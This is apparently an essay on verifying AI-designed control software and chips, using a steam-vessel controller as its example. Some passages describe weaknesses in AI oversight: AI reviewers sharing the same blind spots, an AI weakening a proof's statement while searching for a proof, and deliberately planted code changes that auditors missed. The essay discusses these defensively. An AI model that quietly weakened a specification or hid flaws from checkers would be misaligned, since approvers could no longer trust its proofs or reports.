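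Lost gas production was costing perhaps $1 million a day, and finding all the faults in the software would have taken too long. So the engineers designed the replacement by hand, using methods from the first platforms of this type 20 years earlier. By the time the new computer results arrived, they had finished the design and most of the structure was standing. The deck was successfully installed in April 1993.

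### The Hubble mirror

NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990) describes how the telescope's makers explained away independent evidence that something was wrong with its main mirror, which is 2.4 metres across. The manufacturer, Perkin-Elmer, polished the mirror in cycles, testing its shape with reflected light and then removing glass where the shape was wrong. For the final polishing, it tested the shape with a reflective null corrector, an instrument containing two small mirrors and a lens. The lens had to be within 10 micrometres of its proper position, but it was 1.3 mm away, 130 times the permitted error.

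The investigators' best explanation was that an operator setting the distance had bounced light off the cap on a measuring rod instead of off the end of the rod. Some of the cap's anti-reflective coating had broken away, which made the mistake easy. The adjusting screws then could not move the lens to its supposed position, so someone added spacers. Perkin-Elmer polished the mirror very accurately to the wrong shape. The faulty instrument showed the mirror to be better than the contract required. Hubble's pictures were blurred when it reached orbit in 1990.

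Two other instruments had shown the error on the ground. Perkin-Elmer used one, which imitated a perfect mirror, to align the equipment, and the other, made only of lenses, to measure the curvature at the centre of the finished mirror. Staff blamed the first instrument's result on errors in its own lenses and dismissed the second instrument's result because they thought it was less precise than the reflective instrument.

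They were right that neither instrument was reliable enough to certify the mirror to the required accuracy, about a hundredth of a wavelength of light. But the mirror was off by about 0.4 wavelengths, and the investigators found the two instruments accurate to about 0.14 and 0.02 wavelengths, so either could have revealed the error. A test that is too crude to certify a precise part can still detect a large error in it.

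NASA had even paid another company, Eastman Kodak, to make a spare mirror with different equipment. The investigators had every reason to think the spare had the right shape, but nobody had used it or Kodak's instruments to check the mirror that flew. A full test of the assembled telescope would have cost about as much as the optical assembly, but much simpler tests would have revealed such a large error. The project considered some of these and rejected them.

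Some people who saw the conflicting results were deeply worried, but their concerns never left their division. The company's optical designers did not keep track of how the division used their instruments. Quality staff reported to the project manager and could not enter some important areas. The project was also late, far over budget and at risk of cancellation, which gave everyone a reason to prefer the reassuring result.

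The person approving the vessel can guard against this by deciding how accurate each check is before anyone sees its result. If the hand calculation is accurate to within about 20%, then 20 bar from the simulation and 19 bar from the hand calculation agree well enough. If the hand calculation gives 12 bar, somebody has to explain the difference before work continues, even if everyone trusts the simulation more.

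### Separately written programs

One apparently independent check on software is N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program without talking to one another, and a computer compares the outputs or takes a majority vote. By the mid-1980s, Airbus was using two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps on the A310. In theory, this approach would make software very reliable, assuming the programs failed independently.

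Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared their results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

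Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that there would have been about 127 shared failures if the programs had failed independently.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student recognised only one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. The shared faults appeared at both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of them. Knight and Leveson did not think their specification caused the shared faults.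 They suggested, as one explanation, that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to make the same mistakes. They cautioned that their experiment covered one small program, and that N-version programming might still be useful even if it was less reliable than predicted in theory.

AI has made the experiment easy to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 initial tests, and 27 of those programs never failed in the million tests that followed. On 429 inputs, two or more programs failed together, while about 115 such inputs would be expected if the failures were independent. The most common error was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs used the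 circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The error occurred in all three languages and with agents from different companies.

When Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in every possible set of three, voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. This overstates the benefit, because one very bad program with 10,469 failures accounted for more than half of the original average, and two reasonable programs can easily outvote a bad one. Even with voting, the worst groups failed 419 times.

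For the vessel, a second AI could write its own controller from the same specification, and an engineer could run both on the same simulated sensor readings. A disagreement would mean that one controller was wrong or that the specification was unclear. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because both controllers would share any gap in the specification, such as its failure to cover the stuck sensor.

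### Whether a different AI model is independent

An AI reviewer is cheap enough to use on every line of the controller's code. If an AI also wrote the code, the obvious precaution is to review it with a model from another company. How much that helps depends on how much the two models' mistakes differ, which researchers have measured in several ways.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models were both wrong on one set of tests, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and that more accurate models agreed more often in their errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models and found that their mistakes became more similar as they became more capable. The strongest available reviewer may therefore also be the one most likely to miss the same flaws as the model that produced the design.

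A larger panel does not solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, where independence would have predicted fewer than one. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that the panel was worth:

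9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. People scored between four and six on the same measure across three sets of questions. But the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, which probably favoured the people.

Measuring how often pairs of models fail together can also understate how often every model fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, about twice the share expected from the correlations between pairs. This figure is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems, but a design flaw that all these models missed would get past any panel chosen from them.

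Pairing models from different companies helped only a little in experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, who tested 15 models on true and false statements. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.26 when they came from different families and 0.36 when they came from the same one. But the proportion of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and the mixed pairs did slightly worse when the models' judgements were read in another way. The accuracy of the individual models mattered more than whether they came from different families.

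Most of these experiments used exam-style questions, so their percentages should not be used directly in the beta-factor formula for a steam vessel. They also mostly counted agreement or votes, but a design review does not have to be decided by vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Nobody can tell which model is right on a law exam without knowing the answer, whereas an engineer can often check a lone reviewer's finding by running the sequence of sensor readings it reported as dangerous. The person approving the vessel should therefore test every reviewer's findings, regardless of how many reviewers agree.

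*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closest to this arrangement. Song had AI models look for 150 known errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material together found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a leading model from another company together found 56.7%. Two reviews by the other company's model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so that model may have helped because it was a better reviewer rather than because it differed from the model that wrote the material. Some of Song's records for the same-model reviews are also incomplete. Having the original model review its work in a fresh session, without the conversation that produced it, made no clear difference by itself.

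Even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the errors. Newer models would probably do better, but the 10% in the worked example looks optimistic for an AI reviewer. Planted flaws are also hard to find. In a 2026 benchmark of deliberately altered research code, neither AI auditors nor people helped by AI reliably found the changes.

A second AI model is still worth using to check the vessel's controller, since it costs little and an engineer can test whatever it reports. It should work from the hazard list and the code, without first reading the designer's explanation of why the code is safe. It should not be the only second check, because other kinds of evidence share fewer sources of error with the designer. Measurements of a steel sample and hand calculations chosen by an engineer do not depend on a model's training data. The approver also has to look for shared causes of error elsewhere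 in the project. An AI that designs a circuit and writes its test plan can leave the same case out of both, and a guard that uses the controller's pressure sensor will get the same wrong reading as the controller whenever that sensor sticks.

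## Proving the control code correct

Reviews and tests cover a sample of what a controller might do, whereas a formal proof can cover every case. A proof also helps when the designer is more capable than the checker, because a fairly simple program can check a proof that nobody on the project could have written. But people still have to read the definitions the proof starts from and measure the facts it assumes about the vessel.

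### A proof for the heater

A formal proof about the vessel needs a specification, which states exactly what must always be true, and a model, which describes what the code does and how the plant (the vessel, its water and its heater) responds. The proof derives the specification from the model in small steps. A computer program called a proof checker accepts the proof only if every step follows the rules of logic.

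Suppose the specification requires the pressure to stay below 11.5 bar, half a bar under the limit. In the model of the code, the controller reads the pressure once a second. If the reading is below 11 bar, it runs the heater for the next second, and otherwise it keeps the heater off. The model of the plant makes three assumptions:

- The vessel starts below 11 bar.
- While the heater is on, the pressure rises by at most 0.5 bar per one-second cycle.
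- While the heater is off, the pressure does not rise.

Let pₙ be the pressure at the start of cycle n, and suppose it is below 11.5 bar. Then there are two cases.

- If pₙ < 11, the heater is on, so pₙ₊₁ ≤ pₙ + 0.5 < 11.5.
- If 11 ≤ pₙ < 11.5, the heater is off, so pₙ₊₁ ≤ pₙ < 11.5.

Either way, the pressure is still below 11.5 bar one second later. The vessel starts below 11 bar, so it gets safely through the first cycle, and therefore through the next, and so on for as long as it runs. This reasoning is called induction, and a condition that holds at the start and still holds after each step is called an invariant. In larger programs, finding the right invariant is often the hardest part of the proof.

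For real code, engineers use a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq to write definitions and proofs as a kind of program. A small core called the kernel checks every step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes writing proofs one of the best uses for language models, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

### What people still have to trust

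Nobody on the project needs to follow the reasoning in the heater's proof, even if the AI that wrote it is far better at mathematics than they are. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) lists what the developers of some proved cryptographic code take on trust: the specification, the programs that translate their code into Lean, and the parts of Lean that check the result. They don't have to trust the proofs or any intermediate claims, because Lean checks them.

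The same division works for the vessel, with the physical plant as an extra item.

| Part | How to check it | What an error in it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of what is proved | People compare it with the hazard list | The proof covers only the sensor reading, say, and not the real pressure |
| Model of the code | A translation program produces it, and engineers test or prove that program | The proof is about code that the chip does not run |
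| Model of the plant | Engineers measure the vessel | The proof is about a vessel that does not exist |
| Proof checker and its computer | Engineers run a different proof checker on another machine | A false proof gets through |
| Proof | The proof checker goes through every step | None, because the proof checker rejects a faulty proof |

An approver who doubts the designer should therefore check the statement most carefully. An AI that can edit the statement while it searches for a proof may end up proving something weaker, whether or not it means to. *Updates* (gasstationmanager, 2026) describes a simple precaution for mathematical proofs and software. The statements are kept in a separate directory, human experts can sign off on them, and the tools SafeVerify and Comparator compare the finished proofs with them. For the vessel, people could sign off on the statement before the AI starts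 work and give the AI no way to change the file.

Proof files also need careful handling, because opening one can run malicious code. *ProofStudio* (2026) describes an online service that runs each proof assistant in a virtual machine with no network connection. The developers say they have not formally proved that this isolation is secure.

Some researchers have gone further and proved the proof checker itself correct. *Keel* (2026) describes a proof checker for small programs that run in the core of an operating system. Whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it is safe, which the operating system checks before accepting the program. In early systems of this type, people had to trust both the proof checker and the safety rules it applied. Keel is designed so that people need to trust neither, although they still have to trust Lean and the computer it runs on.

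### The heat left in the metal

The proof for the heater assumed that the pressure stops rising when the heater goes off. A real heating element is hotter than the water around it and keeps making steam for a while after the power goes off. Suppose this leftover heat can add another 0.8 bar. The controller might read 10.99 bar and leave the heater on for one more second, which takes the pressure to 11.49 bar. It then switches the heater off, and the pressure climbs to 12.29 bar, above the limit.

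The proof checker would still be correct to accept the proof, which is valid for a vessel without leftover heat. The error is in the model of the plant, and somebody found it only because they knew about heating elements or had measured one.

Once engineers know about the leftover heat, they can include it. Let hₙ be the rise in pressure still to come from the hot metal, which is between 0 and 0.8 bar, and let c be the pressure at which the controller switches the heater off. The old invariant no longer works, because the pressure can now rise with the heater off, but the sum of p and h does work. After a cycle with the heater on,

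pₙ₊₁ + hₙ₊₁ < c + 0.5 + 0.8.

In a cycle with the heater off, any rise in pressure uses up the same amount of leftover heat, so the sum of the two does not grow. If the sum starts below c + 1.3 bar, the pressure therefore always stays below that figure. To keep the pressure under 12 bar, the controller has to switch the heater off at 10.7 bar or less. If the sensor can read 0.2 bar too low, the limit falls to 10.5 bar.

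The new proof still holds only if its numbers are right. The 0.5 bar may have been measured with a full vessel, but the pressure rises faster when the vessel is half empty. Limescale can also make the element run hotter and store more heat. The model also assumes that the sensor hasn't stuck and that the heater goes off when the controller sends the command, which won't happen if the switch contacts have welded together.

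But the engineers now have these assumptions in writing and can test them. Likewise, to prove Ariane 5's alignment routine correct, somebody would have had to write down an upper limit on the rocket's horizontal speed, which reviewers could then have questioned.

### What AI has made affordable

For years, the standard example of a program proved correct was seL4, a microkernel (the small central part of an operating system). Its proof establishes that about 8,700 lines of C code do exactly what the specification requires for every input. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof for each line of C, and few companies would fund that much work for a steam controller.

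Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports a joint project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The project began from fuzz tests, in which a small program called a harness feeds a library huge numbers of random or altered inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude's task was to prove that no input could make the library crash.

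EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs about 239 compiled test programs for RISC-V, a type of processor. The proofs show that each program would exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. The work took a few weeks, and the proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*).

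The guarantee applies to single-threaded programs with a fixed amount of memory, and to a model of RISC-V and Linux. It doesn't rule out other bugs in the libraries. Claude patched some bugs, so some proofs are about the patched code rather than the published version. Claude also found no proof for some programs.

*Pre-QED* (2026), which calls the project OSS-Verify, explains that the harness served as the specification, so nobody wrote a separate one. If a harness compresses data, decompresses it and checks that nothing has changed, the proof also covers that check. If the harness checks only for crashes, a library that returns wrong answers without crashing could still pass. *Pre-QED* questions whether programs written for fuzzing are a good basis for proofs.

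The few weeks spent on 123 libraries and the 20 person-years spent on one microkernel therefore went into proving different things. The seL4 proof is about whether the program does the right thing, while a no-crash proof is mostly about whether it keeps running. A vessel controller that never turned the heater off would still pass a no-crash proof if it never crashed.

Two other projects from 2026 are closer to seL4 in what they prove. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) covers xv6, a small teaching operating system. In 102 days, AI agents wrote about 1.27 million lines of Rocq to prove that certain properties hold whenever the system runs on a model of the hardware. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, describes agents that wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof to establish security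 properties of the machine code behind Signal, the messaging app.

Someone has to read the definitions that give the theorems their meaning, though not those millions of lines. For xv6, that means 795 definitions in 6,660 lines, plus a model of the processor and other outside material. For Signal, the proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules, which would take a careful reader about 130 hours at 200 lines an hour. The heater's definitions would fit on a page or two, so an approver who can choose a simple controller will have a much easier proof to review.

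### Proofs about machine controllers

Control code suits formal proof better than most software does, because it usually repeats one short cycle, has few inputs and uses a fixed amount of memory. Engineers were proving properties of such code long before language models could help. When the driverless line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in 1998, its builders had proved that the safety-critical software met a mathematical specification. A few years later, French researchers built an analysis program called Astrée and used it to show that the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340, about 132,000 lines of C, could not produce errors such as numerical overflow, which destroyed the first Ariane 5.

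Factories and power stations mostly use programmable logic controllers, rugged computers that read sensors and set outputs in a repeating cycle, much as the vessel's controller does. Engineers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, developed PLCverif to check the programs these controllers run. It turns a program into a mathematical model and searches for a sequence of inputs that breaks a stated requirement. If it finds one, the engineer can try that sequence on the controller.

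Someone still has to translate the English requirements into mathematics. In *Supporting Formal Software Verification with Large Language Models*, Wang, Farrell and colleagues combined an older Claude model with ESBMC, a program that looks for violations in code, and tested the combination on nine control systems from Lockheed Martin. For the vessel, "never run the heater without water" would become a condition linking the water-level reading to the heater command. An engineer should read that condition, which takes about a minute, because ESBMC checks the code only against the condition and not against the original English requirement.

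Proved code can still give wrong results if the software that runs it has a mistake. *From Rocq to Metal* (2026) describes a way of producing proved firmware, the permanent software in a small device, for microcontrollers (cheap one-chip computers). The firmware runs on an interpreter, another program that carries out its instructions. The interpreter is still unproved, including the part that moves data around in memory while the firmware is running. A mistake in that part could change a pressure reading after correct code had stored it.

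Proofs about code may also leave out timing. The heater example assumes a decision every second. If another task holds up the controller for three seconds with the heater on, the pressure could rise by 1.5 bar instead of 0.5, which would take it past 12 bar even without leftover heat. Engineers can prove a limit on the delay, but they need a model of how long each instruction takes on that particular chip.

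### Bugs in software that people had proved

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington published a study of three distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. The developers of each system had proved it correct. By reading and testing the code, the group found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. They found none in the proved protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, although such rules are hard to get right.

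Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the ordinary code that connected the proved part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Three were in specifications, and two were in the tools that checked the proofs. In one system, the connecting code deleted the old copy of some saved data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash at the wrong moment would lose both. The proof had assumed that saving worked. Fonseca's group wrote a testing tool that focused on the boundaries of the proved part and could detect 13 of the bugs.

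On the vessel, the equivalent places are the few lines that convert the sensor's voltage into a pressure and the few that operate the heater switch. If the conversion treats kilopascals as bar, or multiplies by the wrong factor, a controller that has been proved correct will still act on the wrong pressure. Engineers should test these lines heavily because the proof covers only the rest of the code.

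Similar gaps turned up in newer projects. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) concerns a cryptographic library from Cryspen, a company known for formally verified software. The library's formal specification for one encryption method computed a different function from the official US standard, FIPS 203. The error had been there since August 2024. A proof that the code matched the specification might have exposed it, but the developers had set the tool to accept that module without proof. A status page nevertheless listed the module as verified. Symbolic Software is a critic of Cryspen, which has published a response.

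Another case is SP1 Hypercube, software that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. Its maker, Succinct Labs, announced in October 2025 that it was working with the company Nethermind to prove all the core components correct. In a review on an Ethereum Foundation site, Cody Gunton writes that the work established strong security properties for some parts of the system, but also describes limits the developers knew about and other gaps found only later.

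People can also read too much into a correct theorem. Ten AI agents built and proved lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression software zlib. The blogger kirancodes quotes one of the main theorems, which concerns decompressing data that lean-zip itself has compressed. The theorem is useful, but by itself it doesn't cover damaged or malicious files from elsewhere.

AI can write models and specifications faster than people can read them, and in that respect it makes errors in them more likely. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects several examples. In one, researchers asked Claude to model the part of Etcd, a distributed database, that keeps its copies in agreement. Claude returned more or less the textbook version of the algorithm, which passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's actual code. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored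 nearly 100% for correct syntax and about 46% for matching the real program.

Another of their examples comes from a test that used a deliberately false claim, that if 3ˣ = 5 then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). An AI tool translated the claim into Lean and restricted x to whole numbers of zero or more. No such number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows logically from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. A theorem about the vessel could go wrong in the same way. If its assumptions required the water level to be both above and below the heater, the theorem would hold for every controller, including one that never switched the heater off.

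A checker can catch many such errors without reading any proofs. To rule out impossible assumptions, the checker can look for one ordinary run of the vessel that satisfies all of them. The checker can also give the tools a controller with a known fault. If the proof still succeeds, it must be missing something. Tolmach and Klaus also recommend running the model and the real program on the same inputs and comparing the results. This doesn't prove that they match, but it takes little effort and would probably have shown that the textbook algorithm differed from Etcd.

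### Whether a physical system can have a safety proof

Some researchers want to extend proofs from code to the physical world. In 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that mathematical proof is the only way to control AI systems more intelligent than people, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They want computer hardware to run a program only if it comes with a proof that it obeys certain rules. Drones and machines that make DNA would need such proofs too.

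In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more general scheme called Guaranteed Safe AI. It has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may guarantee only that the probability of harm stays below a limit. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this approach with a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI.

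The vessel's proof is a very small example of this scheme, and its world model is the three assumptions about pressure. The dispute is about how far the scheme can scale.

Andrew Dickson, a critic of both proposals, thinks formal verification cannot be extended nearly far enough to stop the worst dangers from AI in the near future. He argues that proofs apply to symbols, and nobody has a complete set of symbolic rules for physics, chemistry or biology that a proof could use. Even with such rules, someone would have to measure the starting conditions accurately enough. He also argues that strong proofs about drones or DNA machines would be extremely valuable if they were practical, so their absence is evidence that they are not.

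Dickson's best example is the 2021 landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used a formal tool to check part of the landing computer's design for internal errors. The check did not cover the parachute, the atmosphere or a faulty transistor. According to one analysis Dickson cites, programming accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so a perfect proof of the software would leave the other 80%.

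This is much harder in biology. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require the world model to predict its effects on a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, which was close to the limit of what was possible. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

Omohundro replied that engineers don't need to prove things about every possible system, because they can design systems whose properties are easy to prove. Every branch of engineering already has equations for the components it uses, and tables of measured values for things like the strength of a bearing. Engineers use them to calculate how likely a design is to fail, and a proof assistant could check those calculations. Omohundro also expects AI to make proofs easy to produce. People could then accept a design from an AI they don't trust,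 if a trusted system has checked its proof.

Readers of the exchange disagreed about how much physics can contribute. One agreed with Omohundro that known physical laws can in principle explain everything in ordinary life. Another answered that nobody can derive the details of how water freezes from those laws. Engineers use different approximations for each problem and rely on measurements at every level. The vessel is an example, since the relation between temperature and steam pressure comes from tables of experimental measurements.

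Another reader argued that a program can be proved never to drive two motors in opposite directions at once, because the requirement concerns only the program's own commands. It is much harder to prove that a program will never do harm elsewhere, such as by setting off an unknown bug in another company's database, because somebody would first have to describe everything in the world that it might damage. When asked whether the aim was to prove that a brain-like AI would always act safely, Omohundro described a narrower aim, to protect infrastructure such as software, cryptography and hardware from attacks by AI.

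Both sides can cite an attack called Rowhammer as evidence. A program that repeatedly reads certain cells in a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring cells that it has no permission to change. A proof that assumes memory stores perfect ones and zeros then doesn't hold for the real computer. Omohundro concludes that engineers should extend their formal models down to the electrical level. But people discovered the effect by experiment, and nobody can tell how many others are missing from current models. Thompson's evolved circuit used a property of its chip that researchers still haven't identified, even though nobody was trying to exploit the chip.

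Dickson seems to be right about the word "guarantee". Suppose the vessel's proof depends on ten measured assumptions and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%. Wider safety limits and more measurements reduce that chance, but a better proof does not. Omohundro is right, though, that simple machines are a much easier case than viruses. Three or four quantities describe the vessel's pressure well enough for most purposes, and an engineer can measure all of them, so a proof is worth having even though it depends on assumptions.

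The person approving the vessel can therefore ask for a proof that the controller commands the heater off in time, given a stated sensor error, delay and rate of pressure rise. Such a proof should now be affordable even for a modest machine, because AI can write it. Before asking whether the proof checker accepted the proof, the approver should read the conditions it assumes and pass each one to somebody who can test it. One condition is that the chip carries out every instruction as its manual describes, and here an AI also designed the chip.

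## Checking a chip design written by AI

If the vessel's chip sometimes adds two numbers wrongly, the heater can stay on too long even though the proof about the control code is valid. Engineers have to find faults like this before the chip is made, because nobody can edit the circuits of a finished chip.

### From a written request to a finished chip

Suppose someone asks an AI for a small chip that reads the vessel's pressure sensor, runs the control code and operates the heater switch. The AI turns the request into a specification and then writes RTL (register-transfer level), code that describes what a digital circuit does. A chip works in steps, paced by a clock, and keeps its data between steps in small stores called registers. RTL specifies what each register will hold after the next clock tick. For example, one line might set the heater register to 0 if the pressure reading is at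 or above the cut-off.

A synthesis program translates the RTL into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and the connections between them. Other programs then place the gates on the silicon and route the wires. The result is the layout, a drawing of every shape the factory has to make. At tape-out, the designers send the layout to the factory.

| Stage | What it produces | What engineers check |
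|---|---|---|
| Specification | The requirements for the chip | Whether they cover the hazard list |
| RTL | Code for the circuit's behaviour at each clock tick | Behaviour, by simulation and formal proof |
| Synthesis | A netlist of gates and connections | Whether the netlist behaves like the RTL |
| Placement and routing | The layout | Signal timing, power use and the factory's design rules |
| Tape-out and manufacture | Sample chips | Behaviour, speed and power, by measurement |

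Timing needs its own check because a circuit with correct logic can still be too slow. If a signal takes longer than one clock cycle to pass through its gates and wires, the next register stores the wrong value. Engineers can estimate the delay after synthesis, but they don't know the exact wire lengths until the layout exists. The layout must also follow design rules, which limit things like the spacing between wires. *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (Chen, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) says that there are thousands of these rules and that the factory and its customer can negotiate many of them. An approver who hears that a layout passed should therefore ask whether anyone agreed to exceptions.

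After tape-out, the factory makes a set of masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) gives an estimated cost of $30 million or more for a mask set on the newest processes. A mistake in the layout can mean paying for new masks and waiting months for new chips, whereas software engineers can often fix a bug found late by sending out a new version. The vessel's chip could use an old and much cheaper process, but the wait would still be long.

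Chip companies spend heavily on checking for this reason, and many still need a second attempt. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, cites a 2024 industry survey in which only 14% of chip projects succeeded with their first silicon. The figure is rough because a vendor sponsored the survey and the companies reported their own results.

Designers can test the RTL on real hardware before tape-out by loading it into a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), the reconfigurable type of chip that Thompson used. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) describes AI agents that wrote and improved a processor this way while a person set the goals and approved the work. The record for the agents that did the detailed work lists 115 simulations, 40 versions prepared for the FPGA and four runs on the board. An FPGA runs the RTL faster than any simulator and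 can reveal errors in it, but not errors in the chip's final layout, because the FPGA has a different layout.

### Why nobody can test every input

One circuit in the vessel's chip adds two 64-bit numbers. Each number has 2⁶⁴ possible values, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, pairs to test. At a billion tests a second, that would take about 10²² years. Most of a chip is harder to test than an adder, because the outputs depend on what the registers already hold as well as on the present inputs.

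Engineers therefore test a sample of random inputs and cases they think are likely to cause trouble. A sample can miss a flaw, as happened with Intel's Pentium processor. In 1994, a mathematician noticed that his Pentium sometimes divided numbers slightly wrongly. The circuit looked up part of each answer in a table, and five entries were missing. Intel estimated that about one in nine billion random divisions gave a wrong result. A simulator running 1,000 random divisions a second would need more than 100 days, on average, to find one. Intel offered to replace the chips and set aside $475 million for the costs.

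Software can run the same kind of test on AI-designed arithmetic circuits, and it covers a similarly small share of the possible inputs. Krishna and colleagues had their AI system, Design Conductor, design a circuit to add and subtract 32-bit numbers. The system generated 918,000 tests, including many awkward cases, and compared the results with those of a trusted software library. The testing was thorough by ordinary standards, but it covered only about one in 20 trillion of the possible pairs of numbers.

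### Proving that two circuits behave identically

When engineers trust an older version of a circuit, equivalence checking avoids the problem by checking whether the new version behaves identically. The tool takes mathematical descriptions of both versions, gives them the same inputs and adds a comparison that produces a 1 whenever their outputs differ. It then searches for an input that produces a 1. If it finds one, an engineer can try that input on both circuits and see which is wrong. If it proves that no such input exists, the two circuits agree on every input, including those nobody thought to test.

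The tool can do this without checking each of the 3.4 × 10³⁸ cases because it uses the structure of the circuits. Suppose the old adder works the way people add on paper, one column at a time from the right. Each column takes one digit from each number and a carry from the column before. All three are 0 or 1, so a column has only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible inputs.

Suppose an AI has redesigned the columns to use fewer gates. If each new column gives the same digit and carry as the old one in all eight cases, the rightmost columns of the two adders agree. The next columns then receive the same carry, so they agree too, and so on to the last. The whole comparison takes 64 × 8 = 512 cases. This is the same induction as in the heater's proof, but over columns instead of seconds.

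A real redesign seldom lines up this neatly with the original. Tools look for internal signals that always match between the two circuits and use them to divide the problem into smaller ones. This usually works well for adders but is harder for multipliers, because two designs can add up their intermediate results in different orders and have few matching signals. The tool may then run out of time, and Wang warns that a timeout does not count as a pass.

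For circuits with registers, the tool also pairs each register in the old version with one in the new version. If every pair starts with the same value, and the logic always gives both registers the same next value, the paired registers stay equal for as long as the chip runs. An AI that improves a circuit by moving or removing registers breaks this pairing, which makes the proof harder.

Even after proving that a rewrite kept a circuit's logic the same, engineers have to repeat the timing and power checks, because two circuits with identical logic can differ in speed and heat. Wang points out that a one-line change to a signal that feeds many parts of a chip can affect the timing over a large area. Engineers therefore can't reliably judge from the size of an edit how many of the earlier results still hold. This matters more with an AI designer, which can easily make another round of changes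 in the last week before tape-out.

A design proven equivalent to an older version also has any faults that version had. Ariane 5's alignment software would have correctly passed an equivalence check against the software on earlier Ariane rockets, since the project had deliberately kept it the same. The rocket would still have been lost, because the old behaviour was wrong for the new flight.

A new design has no older circuit to compare it with. Engineers can still prove that the netlist matches the RTL, which protects against errors in the later steps, but they can check the RTL only against the specification. Someone has to turn that specification into properties to prove, tests to run or a model the design must match, and anything they leave out goes unchecked. A new design also has no history of use. If an old pressure controller has run for ten years in a thousand boilers, its owners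 have probably found most of the situations that make it malfunction, and some of that evidence also applies to an equivalent replacement.

### OpenAI's rewrites for Jalapeño and AMD

In November 2026, OpenAI said that its models had improved circuits in Jalapeño, its first chip for running language models, and that the same approach had been used on AMD processors. This kind of work starts from an existing circuit block, so engineers can require the new block to behave like the original and reject any faster version that doesn't. They don't need to know how the model found the improvement or understand the new circuit in detail.

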